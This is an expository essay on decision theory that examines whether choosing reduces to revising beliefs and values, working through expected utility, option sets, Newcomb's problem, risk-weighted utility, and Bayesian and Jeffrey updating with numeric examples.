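# Whether decision-making can be described as updating beliefs and values

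## The claim and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Most of it assumes that an agent (usually a person, but it can be anything that deliberates and acts) has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and does whatever seems best suited to fulfilling those desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that beliefs and desires or values completely determine what an agent chooses on a given occasion, though not everyone accepts this. If the standard view is right, deciding what to do consists only of forming and revising beliefs and values.

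A woman has a train to catch and can reach the station by bus or taxi. She thinks the bus is 80 per cent likely to get there in time, and she is sure that the taxi will. Catching the train after a cheap bus ride is worth 10 to her, catching it after an expensive taxi ride is worth 7, and missing it is worth 0. Weighted by probability, the bus is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the taxi 7, so the bus is the better choice. Then she hears about roadworks on the bus route, and her confidence in the bus falls to 60 per cent. The bus is now worth 6, so the taxi is better. The taxi would also have been better if her confidence in the bus had stayed at 80 per cent but she had come to care less about money, so that catching the train by taxi was worth 9 to her.

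Once all these numbers are in place, there seems to be nothing left for her to decide. She would probably say, though, that she thought it over and then made up her mind. The dispute is about whether making up her mind was anything more than the changes in the numbers.

### Beliefs, utilities and the rule that joins them

Decision theorists call the probability an agent assigns to something her *credence* in it. Credence runs from 0, when she is certain it is false, to 1, when she is certain it is true. *Utility* is a number for how much she values an outcome. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utilities cover everything that moves a person, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so the word should not be taken to imply selfishness or appetite. Someone who turns down a fourth slice of cake because it would make her sick acts against a desire in the ordinary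 sense, but in line with her utilities.

Something has *derived value* for a person if she values it only because of what she thinks it leads to. The woman cares about catching the train because she believes it will take her to a friend, and she would no longer care if she learned that the friend was away. Something has *ultimate value* for her if she values it for its own sake, whatever she believes it leads to; her friend's happiness might be an example. *Updating* means revising a belief or a value. The usual method for beliefs is Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence, such as the news of the roadworks, should change a credence.

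An *option* is an act that the agent can perform at the moment of choice, under a description she can use. In a case from the same textbook, rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. If she blocks the right shaft, all ten live; if she blocks the wrong one, all ten die; if she blocks neither, one dies. She does not know where the miners are, so "block the shaft the miners are in" is not one of her options. She can only block A, block B, or block neither. If she thinks the two locations equally likely and counts every life the same, her best option is to block neither, which saves nine miners, while blocking either shaft saves five on average. Yet she knows that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten. "Best" in this literature nearly always means best given what the agent believes and values, which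 may not be best given the facts.

Getting from beliefs and values to an act also requires a *decision rule*, which takes credences, utilities and options and returns the acts that count as best. In the cases of the bus and the miners, the rule was to maximise *expected utility*, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A competing rule, worst-case reasoning, favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The textbook applies it to a farmer whose 100 sheep have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote. Even with the antidote, one sheep in a thousand dies. The worst possible outcome is that all the sheep die, whether or not he uses the antidote, so worst-case reasoning gives him no reason to use it, and a reason not to if it costs anything. This is a good argument against the rule, and it also shows that the same beliefs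 and values can yield different acts under different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats the rule as a separate component of the theory, alongside the probabilities and the utilities. Anyone who holds that beliefs and values fix the best act is therefore assuming some rule.

*Deliberation* is thinking about what to do while the question is still open. An *intention* is the state of having settled on doing something, now or later. If the woman settles on Monday that she will take the bus on Friday, she stops comparing it with the taxi and starts working out when to leave the house. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) built a theory on this feature of intentions, treating them as parts of incomplete plans that people then use in further reasoning about what to do.

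Two kinds of agent recur in the literature. An *ideal agent* has coherent beliefs (her credences that the bus will be on time and that it will be late add up to 1, for example) and sees all their logical consequences without needing time or effort. She can therefore be unsure about the weather, but not about arithmetic. A *bounded agent*, which includes every actual agent, has limited time, memory or computing power.

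### Three readings of the claim

"Choice depends only on beliefs and values" can mean at least three things. On the *normative* reading, an agent's beliefs and values determine which of her options are best, regardless of how she decides or what she chooses. On the *psychological* reading, deciding consists only of changes in belief and value, with no further step of choosing. On the *modelling* reading, an observer can predict what she will choose from her beliefs and values alone.

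These readings grew out of different lines of work. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes three uses of the theory. The normative use is to work out what people ought to prefer. The interpretive use is to infer people's beliefs and desires from their preferences. The descriptive use, mostly in psychology and economics, is to model what people in fact choose. The modelling reading draws on the interpretive and descriptive work. The psychological reading comes mainly from the philosophy of action, where philosophers disagree about what an intention is.

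The normative reading can hold where the modelling reading fails. Buchak describes someone who generally takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 per cent, but who one day leaves it at home although she thinks rain is almost certain. It is natural to say that her beliefs and values had not changed, and that on this occasion she was careless, confused or weak-willed. Taking the umbrella was still the best act given her beliefs and values, but an observer who knew only those would have wrongly predicted that she would take it.

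A single lapse might be noise, but an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, recounted in Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, is a more serious case. They asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. One pair of options was to save 200 people for certain, or to take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other was to lose 400 lives for certain, or to take a one-third chance of losing none and a two-thirds chance of losing all 600. The two pairs describe the same choice, yet people tend to prefer the certain result in the first wording and the gamble in the second. If someone cares only about how many people live, her beliefs and values cannot account for this switch, so an observer also has to know how the question was phrased to predict her choice.

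A defender of the modelling reading can reply that the wording changes what people value, as it sometimes does. The philosopher Frederic Schick imagined a surgeon who is operating on a murderer and gives one utility to "the patient lives" and another to "the murderer lives", though the two phrases report the same event. But if any difference in description may count as a difference in value, no pattern of choices could conflict with the theory. Buchak points out that we then learn very little about people by attributing beliefs and desires to them on that basis.

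Bermúdez went further, concluding from such cases that no single version of decision theory can be used both to assess choices and to predict them, because assessing choices requires treating the two wordings as one option and predicting them requires treating the wordings as two. He argued that the same holds for guiding one's own decisions, and that because the three uses depend on one another, the theory cannot properly be used for any of them. Buchak finds the incompatibility mostly convincing but reasonably resists the last step, since a theory may be a sound standard for judging choices without being much help in making or predicting them.

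The psychological reading can fail separately. Suppose that by Monday evening the woman has concluded that the bus is best for Friday, has nothing more to learn, and is not wavering about what she wants. She may still not decide until Tuesday. What Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls the desire-belief model reduces intentions to certain desires and beliefs, so if it is correct, her desires or beliefs must have changed on Tuesday. Bratman objects that intentions control conduct, have inertia (people do not reopen the question every few minutes), and feed into later reasoning. A preference for the bus, plus a belief that the bus is best, does not obviously do all of that. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that desires and beliefs can do it. The normative reading does not depend on who is right, because the bus was already the best option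 on Monday.

Accurate prediction would not prove the psychological reading correct. Some theorists, whom Buchak calls formalists, regard utility as a convenient way of representing preferences, not as something real in the agent. A formalist can predict choices from a table of probabilities and utilities without supposing that anything like the table exists in the agent's mind.

### From Hume to Simon

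The idea that belief and desire play different roles in decisions goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers what causes what, but motivation comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic would not interest him otherwise. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also saw that correcting a belief can remove a desire. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it once he is convinced that he was mistaken.

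In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure beliefs and values numerically, which Hume had lacked. Suppose that someone wants a prize and does not care in itself how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between getting the prize on heads and getting it on tails, her credence in each must be 0.5. If she would rather get it on heads, she thinks heads more likely. Ramsey had to assume that people act on their beliefs and values, so the claim was a premise of his measurement. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to everyday acts, such as breaking a possibly rotten sixth egg into an omelette, and proved that sufficiently consistent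 preferences reveal both an agent's probabilities and her utilities.

The best-known objection came a year later, from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. The classical theory requires an agent to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank these values consistently, and, in its probabilistic version, attach a definite probability to each outcome. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than introspection suggests, but saw no reason to count on that. According to Hertwig and Kozyreva, he later wrote that rational choice theory deserved a home in Platonic heaven but had no place in the real world.

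### When the agent cannot do the calculation

Simon's example was chess. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. In principle every position is won, lost or drawn. A human player can recognise only some positions as *clearly* won, and Simon thought good players search for a line that leads to one of those. When he tried this himself on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

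Suppose a chess player has a move that forces a win. She knows the rules, sees the board and wants above all to win, so her beliefs and values already imply that this move is best. But she may not know which move it is. Likewise, any bounded agent's beliefs and values may imply that a certain act is best without the agent knowing it, because the agent cannot carry out the reasoning needed to reach that conclusion.

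Savage was aware of the difficulty. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he considered a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Under the theory she cannot be unsure of the digit, because it follows logically from the definition of π, and a coherent agent already has credence 1 in whatever follows logically from what she knows.

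This affects the three readings to different degrees. The normative reading still holds, at least as an account of what would be best for an ideal agent with the same information and values. The modelling reading holds only if the observer also knows how much the gambler can compute. An observer who worked out the digit of π and assumed that the gambler would bet on it would usually be wrong. The psychological reading has to account for a kind of change in a bounded agent's deliberation that Bayes' rule was not designed to describe. When the chess player finally sees the winning move, her beliefs change, although she has received no new evidence from the board. Until then she can be in real doubt about a question that her beliefs and values already answer, which is also relevant to why deliberation feels like free choice.

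Philosophers disagree about whether such limits should lower the standard. Some think the standard stays the same and that bounded agents who fail to meet it fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where children and adults need different lessons but the same axioms determine whether their sums are right. Others doubt that a standard nobody can meet is the right one. No person could check all of her beliefs for consistency, and some epistemologists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, conclude that rationality does not require complete consistency. Savage would have liked a theory that accounted for the effort that thinking takes, but he suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox, and admitted that he could not prove it.

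## Working out the best act from beliefs and values

Working out the best act is infeasible in chess, but it takes a few seconds when an agent has two options and is unsure about only one thing. Suppose a driver can cross a city by the motorway or a back road. The motorway is faster unless there is a jam, while the back road takes equally long in any traffic. She gives a utility of 100 to taking a clear motorway, 0 to taking a jammed one, and 60 to taking the back road. Her credence in a jam is 0.3. Which road is better for her, given these numbers?

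### The procedure

Decision theorists start by listing the options, which here are the two roads. Then they list the *states*, the circumstances that determine what each option would lead to. The states here are a clear motorway and a jam. Each combination of an option and a state gives an outcome. The agent's credences measure how likely they think each state is, and their utilities measure how much they value each outcome.

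| | Clear motorway (0.7) | Jam (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | 100 | 0 |
| Take the back road | 60 | 60 |

Such a table is easy to draw badly. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam and takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her states. If she is going to pass, studying only means she has less fun, and the same is true if she is going to fail, so she concludes that she should not study. She has overlooked that studying makes her more likely to pass. The states have to be independent of the options, although decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence this requires. The outcomes also have to include everything the agent cares about. If the driver hates motorways after dark, 100 is too high for a trip at night.

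The last step is to apply a decision rule, and the standard one is to maximise expected utility. If an option A leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ, and Cr and U stand for the agent's credences and utilities, then

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

The motorway has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and the back road has one of 60, so the motorway is best. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since the driver knows that no trip on the motorway will be worth exactly 70 to her, just as no roll of a die gives its expected value of 3.5.

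If her credence in a jam is p, the motorway is worth 100 × (1 − p). This is more than the back road's 60 if p is below 0.4, and equal to it if p is exactly 0.4. A radio report that moved her credence from 0.3 to 0.35 would change her beliefs without changing what is best for her. A report that moved it to 0.45 would make the back road better, by 60 to 55.

An unlikely outcome can determine which act is best if the stakes are high enough, and even experts overlook this. In 1980 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a policy that passes only if all 1,000 eligible voters vote for it. He claimed that rational citizens who care only about the common good will each vote only if they are reasonably sure that the other 999 will. But suppose that the inconvenience of voting reduces welfare by 1 unit per voter and that the policy would increase the population's welfare by more than 1,000 units. Then,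 as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows, such a citizen should vote even with a credence of only 0.001 that everyone else will.

The rule specifies only which acts a rational agent chooses, so a driver who takes the motorway out of habit, without calculating that it is the best road, still satisfies the rule.

### Which acts are options

Working out the best act also requires a list of the available options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Objects of Choice* (2020) that even someone who knew all of a rational agent's credences and utilities could not predict her choice without also knowing her options. For example, the driver might well prefer a helicopter to either road, but a helicopter isn't one of the options.

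*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a case that shows how much depends on the way the rows are worded. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient for a minor skin condition and has three drugs. Drug A would relieve the symptoms without curing him. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but she cannot find out which. Suppose that a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. If she thinks B and C equally likely to be the cure, each is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, so she should give drug A, which is worth 8. Now suppose that drug B is in fact the cure. Giving drug B is then the same act as curing the patient, but the row for "give drug B" scores −495, while a row for "cure the patient" would score 10 and come out best.

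Jill cannot simply decide to cure the patient, just as the rescuer in the flooded mine cannot simply decide to block the correct shaft. She is certain she can cure the patient, because she knows that one of the acts open to her would do it, but she doesn't know which one. So an act doesn't count as an option just because she knows she can do it. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz sets the stricter condition that an agent must be able to become certain that she is performing an option merely by deciding on it.

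Hardly any ordinary act meets this condition. Jill may be sure she can give drug A, but she can't if someone has put drug C in its packet. She may not even be able to give whatever is in the packet marked A, because the packet could be empty or she could be about to have a seizure. Schwarz concludes that, strictly speaking, people choose between acts of trying, which he calls *willings*.

*Objects of Choice* gives a good argument for this. Suppose raising her arms were one of Jill's options. Nobody who is paralysed can raise her arms, so when Jill works out what raising them would be worth, she leaves out every possibility in which she is paralysed. If she dreads paralysis, raising her arms will score higher than keeping still, and she will seem to have a reason to raise them even though it would do her no good. Trying to raise them has no such advantage, since a paralysed person can also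 try. The difference rarely matters for the driver. Her car might not start, but that would be about equally bad for both plans, so she can keep treating the two roads as her options.

Willings raise a different difficulty, because the person choosing may be unable to describe one precisely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his whole posture to the wind and the quirks of his rifle, and so in effect chooses among thousands of slightly different joint positions. "Trying to hit the target" covers all of them, and a description that fitted only one would have to include angles he doesn't know.

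Schwarz takes his solution from robotics. An engineer can give a robot a set of internal commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and let it learn what each one tends to do. X₂ might usually lift the left arm, but press it against a wall if one is in the way. The robot then chooses among commands, not movements. X₂ is only a label with no descriptive content, to which the robot attaches beliefs about consequences. Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work in roughly this way. When we say someone is trying to lift his arm, we mean he is issuing whichever command he expects to lift it.

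The list of options is, in one sense, a third ingredient alongside beliefs and values. We can't infer from the driver's credences and utilities which commands she can issue, and this can depend on facts she knows nothing about. In one philosophers' example, a demon is waiting to strike her down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, which excludes such cases without solving them.

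But his account also treats most of what people ordinarily call ability as belief. Whether the packet contains drug A, whether the car will start and whether there is a third road behind the station are all questions about what a given effort would lead to. A driver who suddenly remembers the third road gains a new belief about where her steering could take her, not a new command. Her repertoire of commands stays the same while she deliberates. An observer has to know that repertoire to predict what she will do, but it gives no reason to think that deciding involves revising anything other than beliefs and values.

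### Newcomb's problem and the choice of a rule

The decision rule is harder to absorb into beliefs and values. Even people who agree that one should maximise expected utility disagree about how to calculate it. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Whichever choice she makes, she is 99 per cent confident that the predictor expected it. She cares only about getting as much money as possible.

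Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by how likely it is given that she performs the act. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so on this view she should take one box.

Causal decision theorists count only what her act would bring about, and her choice now cannot affect whether the million is in the box. If q is her credence that it is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis (1981) stated the theory in terms of *dependency hypotheses*, which are full accounts of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She weights outcomes by her credence in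 each hypothesis, without first supposing that she has performed the act.

Evidential and causal theorists each accuse the other side of something like the mistake of the student who decided not to study. Evidential theorists require that the agent's choice give no evidence about the states in a table, while causal theorists require that it not influence them. The two calculations agree about the driver as long as her choice of road neither causes a jam nor indicates one. They could differ if thousands of other drivers reasoned exactly as she does, because her choosing the motorway would then be a sign that it was filling up, even though her own car would make almost no difference.

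Supporters of taking one box argue that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand, so anyone who wants money should want to be in the first group. Their opponents reply, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that people who fly business class are also richer on average than people who fly economy, but that this is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. Those who took one box and got a million were in effect choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. A friend who could see inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty, and she knows this without asking.

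The evidential calculation also has the odd consequence that an agent should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. Once she has seen inside, taking both boxes is better even by the evidential calculation, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty.

A more realistic case comes from the tobacco industry, which once suggested that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Suppose that someone is convinced of this, that smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −10, and that her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. By the evidential calculation, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −2, so she should give up. This is hard to accept, because she is sure that giving up would do nothing for her health. Causal theorists face a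 different difficulty, which is that agents who follow their advice in Newcomb's problem usually end up poorer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists accept that it would be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but insist that taking one box is still irrational when the time comes.

Two people facing Newcomb's problem could have the same credences about the predictor, the boxes and what causes what, and the same desire for money, but still disagree about which boxes to take. Their disagreement seems to come from the decision rules they follow.

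Jeffrey's version of evidential theory comes closest to doing without a separate rule. It assigns utilities to acts as well as to outcomes, and an act's expected utility equals its utility, which measures how much the agent wants to perform it. The rule then becomes "do what you most want to do". Causal theorists object that this utility actually measures how glad she would be to learn that she was going to perform the act, and that the aim of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news. They can add, correctly, that their own theory also uses only beliefs and values, since people can believe dependency hypotheses. But this leaves open which of her beliefs an agent should use to weight the outcomes.

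Treating the rule itself as a belief, such as the belief that it is rational to take both boxes, does not remove the need for a rule. Such a belief leads to an act only if something in the agent connects what she thinks is rational with what she does, and this connection would itself be a rule. If there is one correct rule for everybody, the normative reading still holds, because two people with the same beliefs and values will have the same best act. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what that rule is without agreeing, so an observer who wants to predict someone's choice has to find out which rule that person follows.

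### Attitudes to risk

Both sides in Newcomb's problem assume that an agent should judge acts by their average value. Buchak questions this in *Risk and Tradeoffs* with an example of two people who would each rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk having nothing. Standard theory can give the coin flip a lower average value than the sure $50 only by assuming that both people value the second $50 less than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

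This is hard to dismiss as a quibble about psychology, because the theory does not fit everyone's choices, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. In Buchak's version of his example, people choose first between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4.

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| L1 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| L2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| L3 | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
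| L4 | $1 million for certain |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since the chances are nearly the same and the prize is much larger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, since they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had a million for certain. No utilities fit both preferences. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. If L1 is better than L2, then 0.1 × U($5m) > 0.11 × U($1m). If L4 is better than L3, then U($1m) > 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.1 × U($5m). Subtracting 0.89 × U($1m) from both sides gives 0.11 × U($1m) > 0.1 × U($5m), which contradicts the first inequality.

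Buchak does not think that people with these preferences are irrational. She adds a *risk function*, r, which turns the probability of doing better than the worst outcome into the weight that the agent gives to that possibility. If an option has two outcomes, and p is the probability of the better one, its value is

U(worse) + r(p) × [U(better) − U(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. For a cautious driver, the motorway is worth 0 + 0.7² × 100 = 49, which is less than the 60 of the back road. She takes the motorway only if her credence in a jam is below about 0.225, whereas the original driver takes it if hers is below 0.4.

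When there are more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst and adds each increase in value from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. This rule allows the Allais preferences for L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. If r(p) = p² and the agent values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, L1 scores 0.02 and L2 scores 0.0121, while L3 scores 0.9901 and L4 scores 1.

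Buchak holds that the risk function corresponds to neither beliefs nor desires. The cautious driver and the original one both give a jam a credence of 0.3 and attach the same utilities to the outcomes. They differ in how they pursue what they want, because the cautious driver gives priority to a guaranteed minimum while the original driver goes by the average. If Buchak is right, beliefs and values alone do not determine the best act, even when everyone agrees on the formula.

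Long-run averages provide only a limited defence of expected utility. If the driver makes the trip on 1,000 mornings and the jams are independent, the motorway will almost certainly average close to 70, so a cautious driver who avoids it gives up about 10 a day. But over that many trips the motorway is not much of a gamble, and even a cautious driver could choose it for the whole series while avoiding it on a single important trip. The defence also fails when losses carry over from one round to the next. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who repeatedly stakes everything on start-ups with a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold return. Each investment doubles her money on average, but her chance of avoiding bankruptcy for ten rounds is about one in ten million.

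The other reply accepts the Allais preferences and denies that they conflict with expected utility. The contradiction arose because "nothing" had the same utility in every gamble. Someone who ends up with nothing after choosing L3 has turned down a certain million, whereas after choosing L1 she has merely had the likely result. If she cares about the difference, these are different outcomes and can have different utilities. A dying man might have the same preferences about a draw held after his death, with the money going to his children. He would not live to regret the result, but he might object to running avoidable risks. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. No utilities for "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" can explain this. Redescribing the outcomes looks natural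 here, because she obviously also cares about fairness.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021) argue against defending the theory by redescribing outcomes, in the Allais case among others. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, answers that such critics generally assume that people can value only material goods. He is surely right that people care about other things. But, as with Schick's surgeon, a theorist could explain any choice by inventing a suitable value. One can guard against this by looking for independent evidence of what people want. Redescription also makes it harder to measure utilities, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* admits. A standard method is to ask people to compare outcomes with lotteries over other outcomes, but no lottery can have "Abbie gets the treat without any lottery" as a prize.

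The philosopher Richard Pettigrew made the redescription precise in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it, and calculates them from Buchak's formula. For the cautious driver, he would multiply the utility of a clear run by r(0.7) ÷ 0.7 = 0.7, so that a clear run *after risking a jam* is worth 70 instead of 100. He would multiply the utility of the jam by (1 − 0.49) ÷ 0.3 = 1.7, which leaves it at 0. The ordinary formula now gives the motorway 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 0 = 49, the same as Buchak's figure. The method works for all the preferences that Buchak's theory permits, and because the risk function fixes the new utilities, nobody can adjust them at will to fit any choice. Pettigrew sees nothing strange in valuing an outcome partly for how it came about. Someone can reasonably think it worse to kill a person herself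 than for someone else to kill that person.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that the arithmetic works but calls the new utilities "a muddle" of two different attitudes. The driver's case illustrates her objection. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 100 to all the driver's original utilities should make no difference. The driver still chooses the back road, by 160 to 149, but the new utilities are now 0.7 × 200 = 140 for a clear run on the motorway and 1.7 × 100 = 170 for a jam, as if she preferred the jam. These numbers can hardly measure what she wants. They also change with her beliefs. On the original scale, if a traffic report lowers her credence in a clear motorway from 0.7 to 0.5, the new utility of a clear run falls from 70 to 50, although she cares about time and risk exactly as before.

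*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) offers a better way to count caution as a value. It argues that people have desires about chances themselves, as well as about the things they have a chance of getting. The cautious driver might value a clear run at 100 and a 70 per cent chance of one at only 49. A traffic report would then change her belief about which chance she has, but not how much she desires each chance. This fits Bob well, and where the risk is a matter of objective chance, as with a coin or a lottery, it lets beliefs and values determine the best act after all. But if the jam has already formed, or failed to form, its objective chance is 1 or 0, and the driver's credence of 0.3 reflects only her ignorance. If she is still just as cautious, it is less clear that she has a desire about chances, and Buchak's risk function, which applies directly to credences, seems to describe her better.

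## Telling changes of belief from changes of value

A driver who hears of a jam on the motorway and turns onto the back road wants something different from what she wanted five minutes earlier. She has changed her mind, but that could mean she has changed a belief, a value or both. If deciding is only a matter of revising beliefs and values, there should be a way to tell the two revisions apart, and ideally a rule for each. Decision theorists have a well-established rule for revising beliefs, which also covers derived values because these depend on beliefs. They have no agreed rule for revising ultimate values. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have hoped to avoid needing one by treating values as a special kind of belief.

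### Bayes' rule and the radio report

Suppose the driver sets out with a credence of 0.3 in a jam, which makes the motorway worth 70 to her and the back road 60. The radio then reports a jam. She knows that the station reports a jam 80 per cent of the time when there is one, and 10 per cent of the time when the road is clear, perhaps because nobody has told the presenter that an earlier jam is over. Bayes' rule is

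Cr(jam | report) = Cr(report | jam) × Cr(jam) ÷ Cr(report),

where the vertical bar means "given". She might hear the report because of a real jam, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or because of a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Her credence that she would hear it was therefore 0.31, and her new credence in a jam is 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.77. The motorway is now worth about 23 to her. The back road is still worth 60, so she should take it.

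Another driver with the same utilities might have started with a credence of only 0.05 in a jam. The same report would raise it to about 0.3, so he should stay on the motorway. Both drivers update by the same rule, but they should act differently because they started with different beliefs.

Evidence is often less clear than this. If the radio crackles, the driver may be only 60 per cent sure that the presenter named her motorway. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) describes Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases, which takes a weighted average of the credences she would have if she were certain either way. If the presenter named her motorway, her credence in a jam should be 0.77. If not, it should be about 0.09, since silence about her motorway is some evidence that it is clear. Her new credence is 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 0.5, and the back road is still better, by 60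 to 50.

### Values that change because beliefs do

The report lowered the value of taking the motorway from 70 to 23, so in one sense the driver's values changed. Jeffrey's theory of desirability shows why this was really a change of belief. His formula, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) present it in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, is

V(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) × V(A and Sₙ).

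V(A) is how desirable the agent finds A, and S₁ to Sₙ are the different ways A might come true. A can be an act or anything else that might be the case, such as rain tomorrow or a win for the local team.

Suppose the driver wants to be in the city by six because she hopes to have dinner with her sister. Arriving by six is worth 90 to her if her sister comes and 10 if she does not. Her credence that her sister will come is 0.95, so she values arriving by six at 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86. Her sister then messages that she is probably stuck at work. The driver's credence falls to 0.1, and the value of arriving by six falls to 18. She has lost most of her desire to be on time, but she values dinner with her sister as much as before.

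When someone's desire for A changes, we can test whether her values have changed by describing the ways A might come true, in enough detail to include everything she cares about, and checking whether she values each of them as she did before. If she does, only her beliefs have changed. Much of what people call a change in their values would probably turn out to be a change in belief. A manager who says she has come to value honesty over politeness may have learned how much trouble evasive colleagues cause. Someone who no longer enjoys video games may now expect a duller evening from them, but might enjoy an evening like the old ones as much as ever.

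The test is harder to apply to animals. In the forum discussion *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one commenter describes a dog that is poked with a hot poker immediately after barking, and barks less from then on. The commenter takes this to be a change in how much the dog values barking. Another replies that the dog dislikes pain as much as before but has learned that barking leads to it. The first commenter doubts that a dog represents causes at all, and suggests that the pain weakens the connections in its brain that lead to barking. If so, it would be arbitrary to call the change one of belief or one of value. The dog's later behavior could provide some evidence. If it barks again as soon as it sees that the poker has gone, the second commenter's description fits well. If it stays quiet for years, however clear it is that nobody will hurt it, it may have acquired a dislike of barking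 that no longer depends on any belief about pain.

### When ultimate values change

Jeffrey's formula calculates the value of one thing from the values of more specific things, but the values of the most specific things have to come from somewhere else. Suppose someone has only ever cared about wild places as somewhere to walk, and after a month in the mountains she comes to care about them for their own sake. She cannot use Bayes' rule to work out how much she should now care, because the rule requires a hypothesis and an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Her month in the mountains is not obviously evidence for any hypothesis about what she ultimately values, and may simply have made her care.

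She did not choose this new concern either. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has remarked that we do not choose our desires from a menu. A person can choose to spend a month in the mountains, but cannot choose to care about them in the same way. People do sometimes try to change what they value, for example by going to the opera in the hope of growing to like it. Standard decision theory handles this easily, because they make that choice by their present values. They may want to share a spouse's pleasure in opera, and learning to like it would be a means to that. By the same reasoning, agents will usually resist changes to their ultimate values, since they would probably do less for what they care about now if they came to care about other things.

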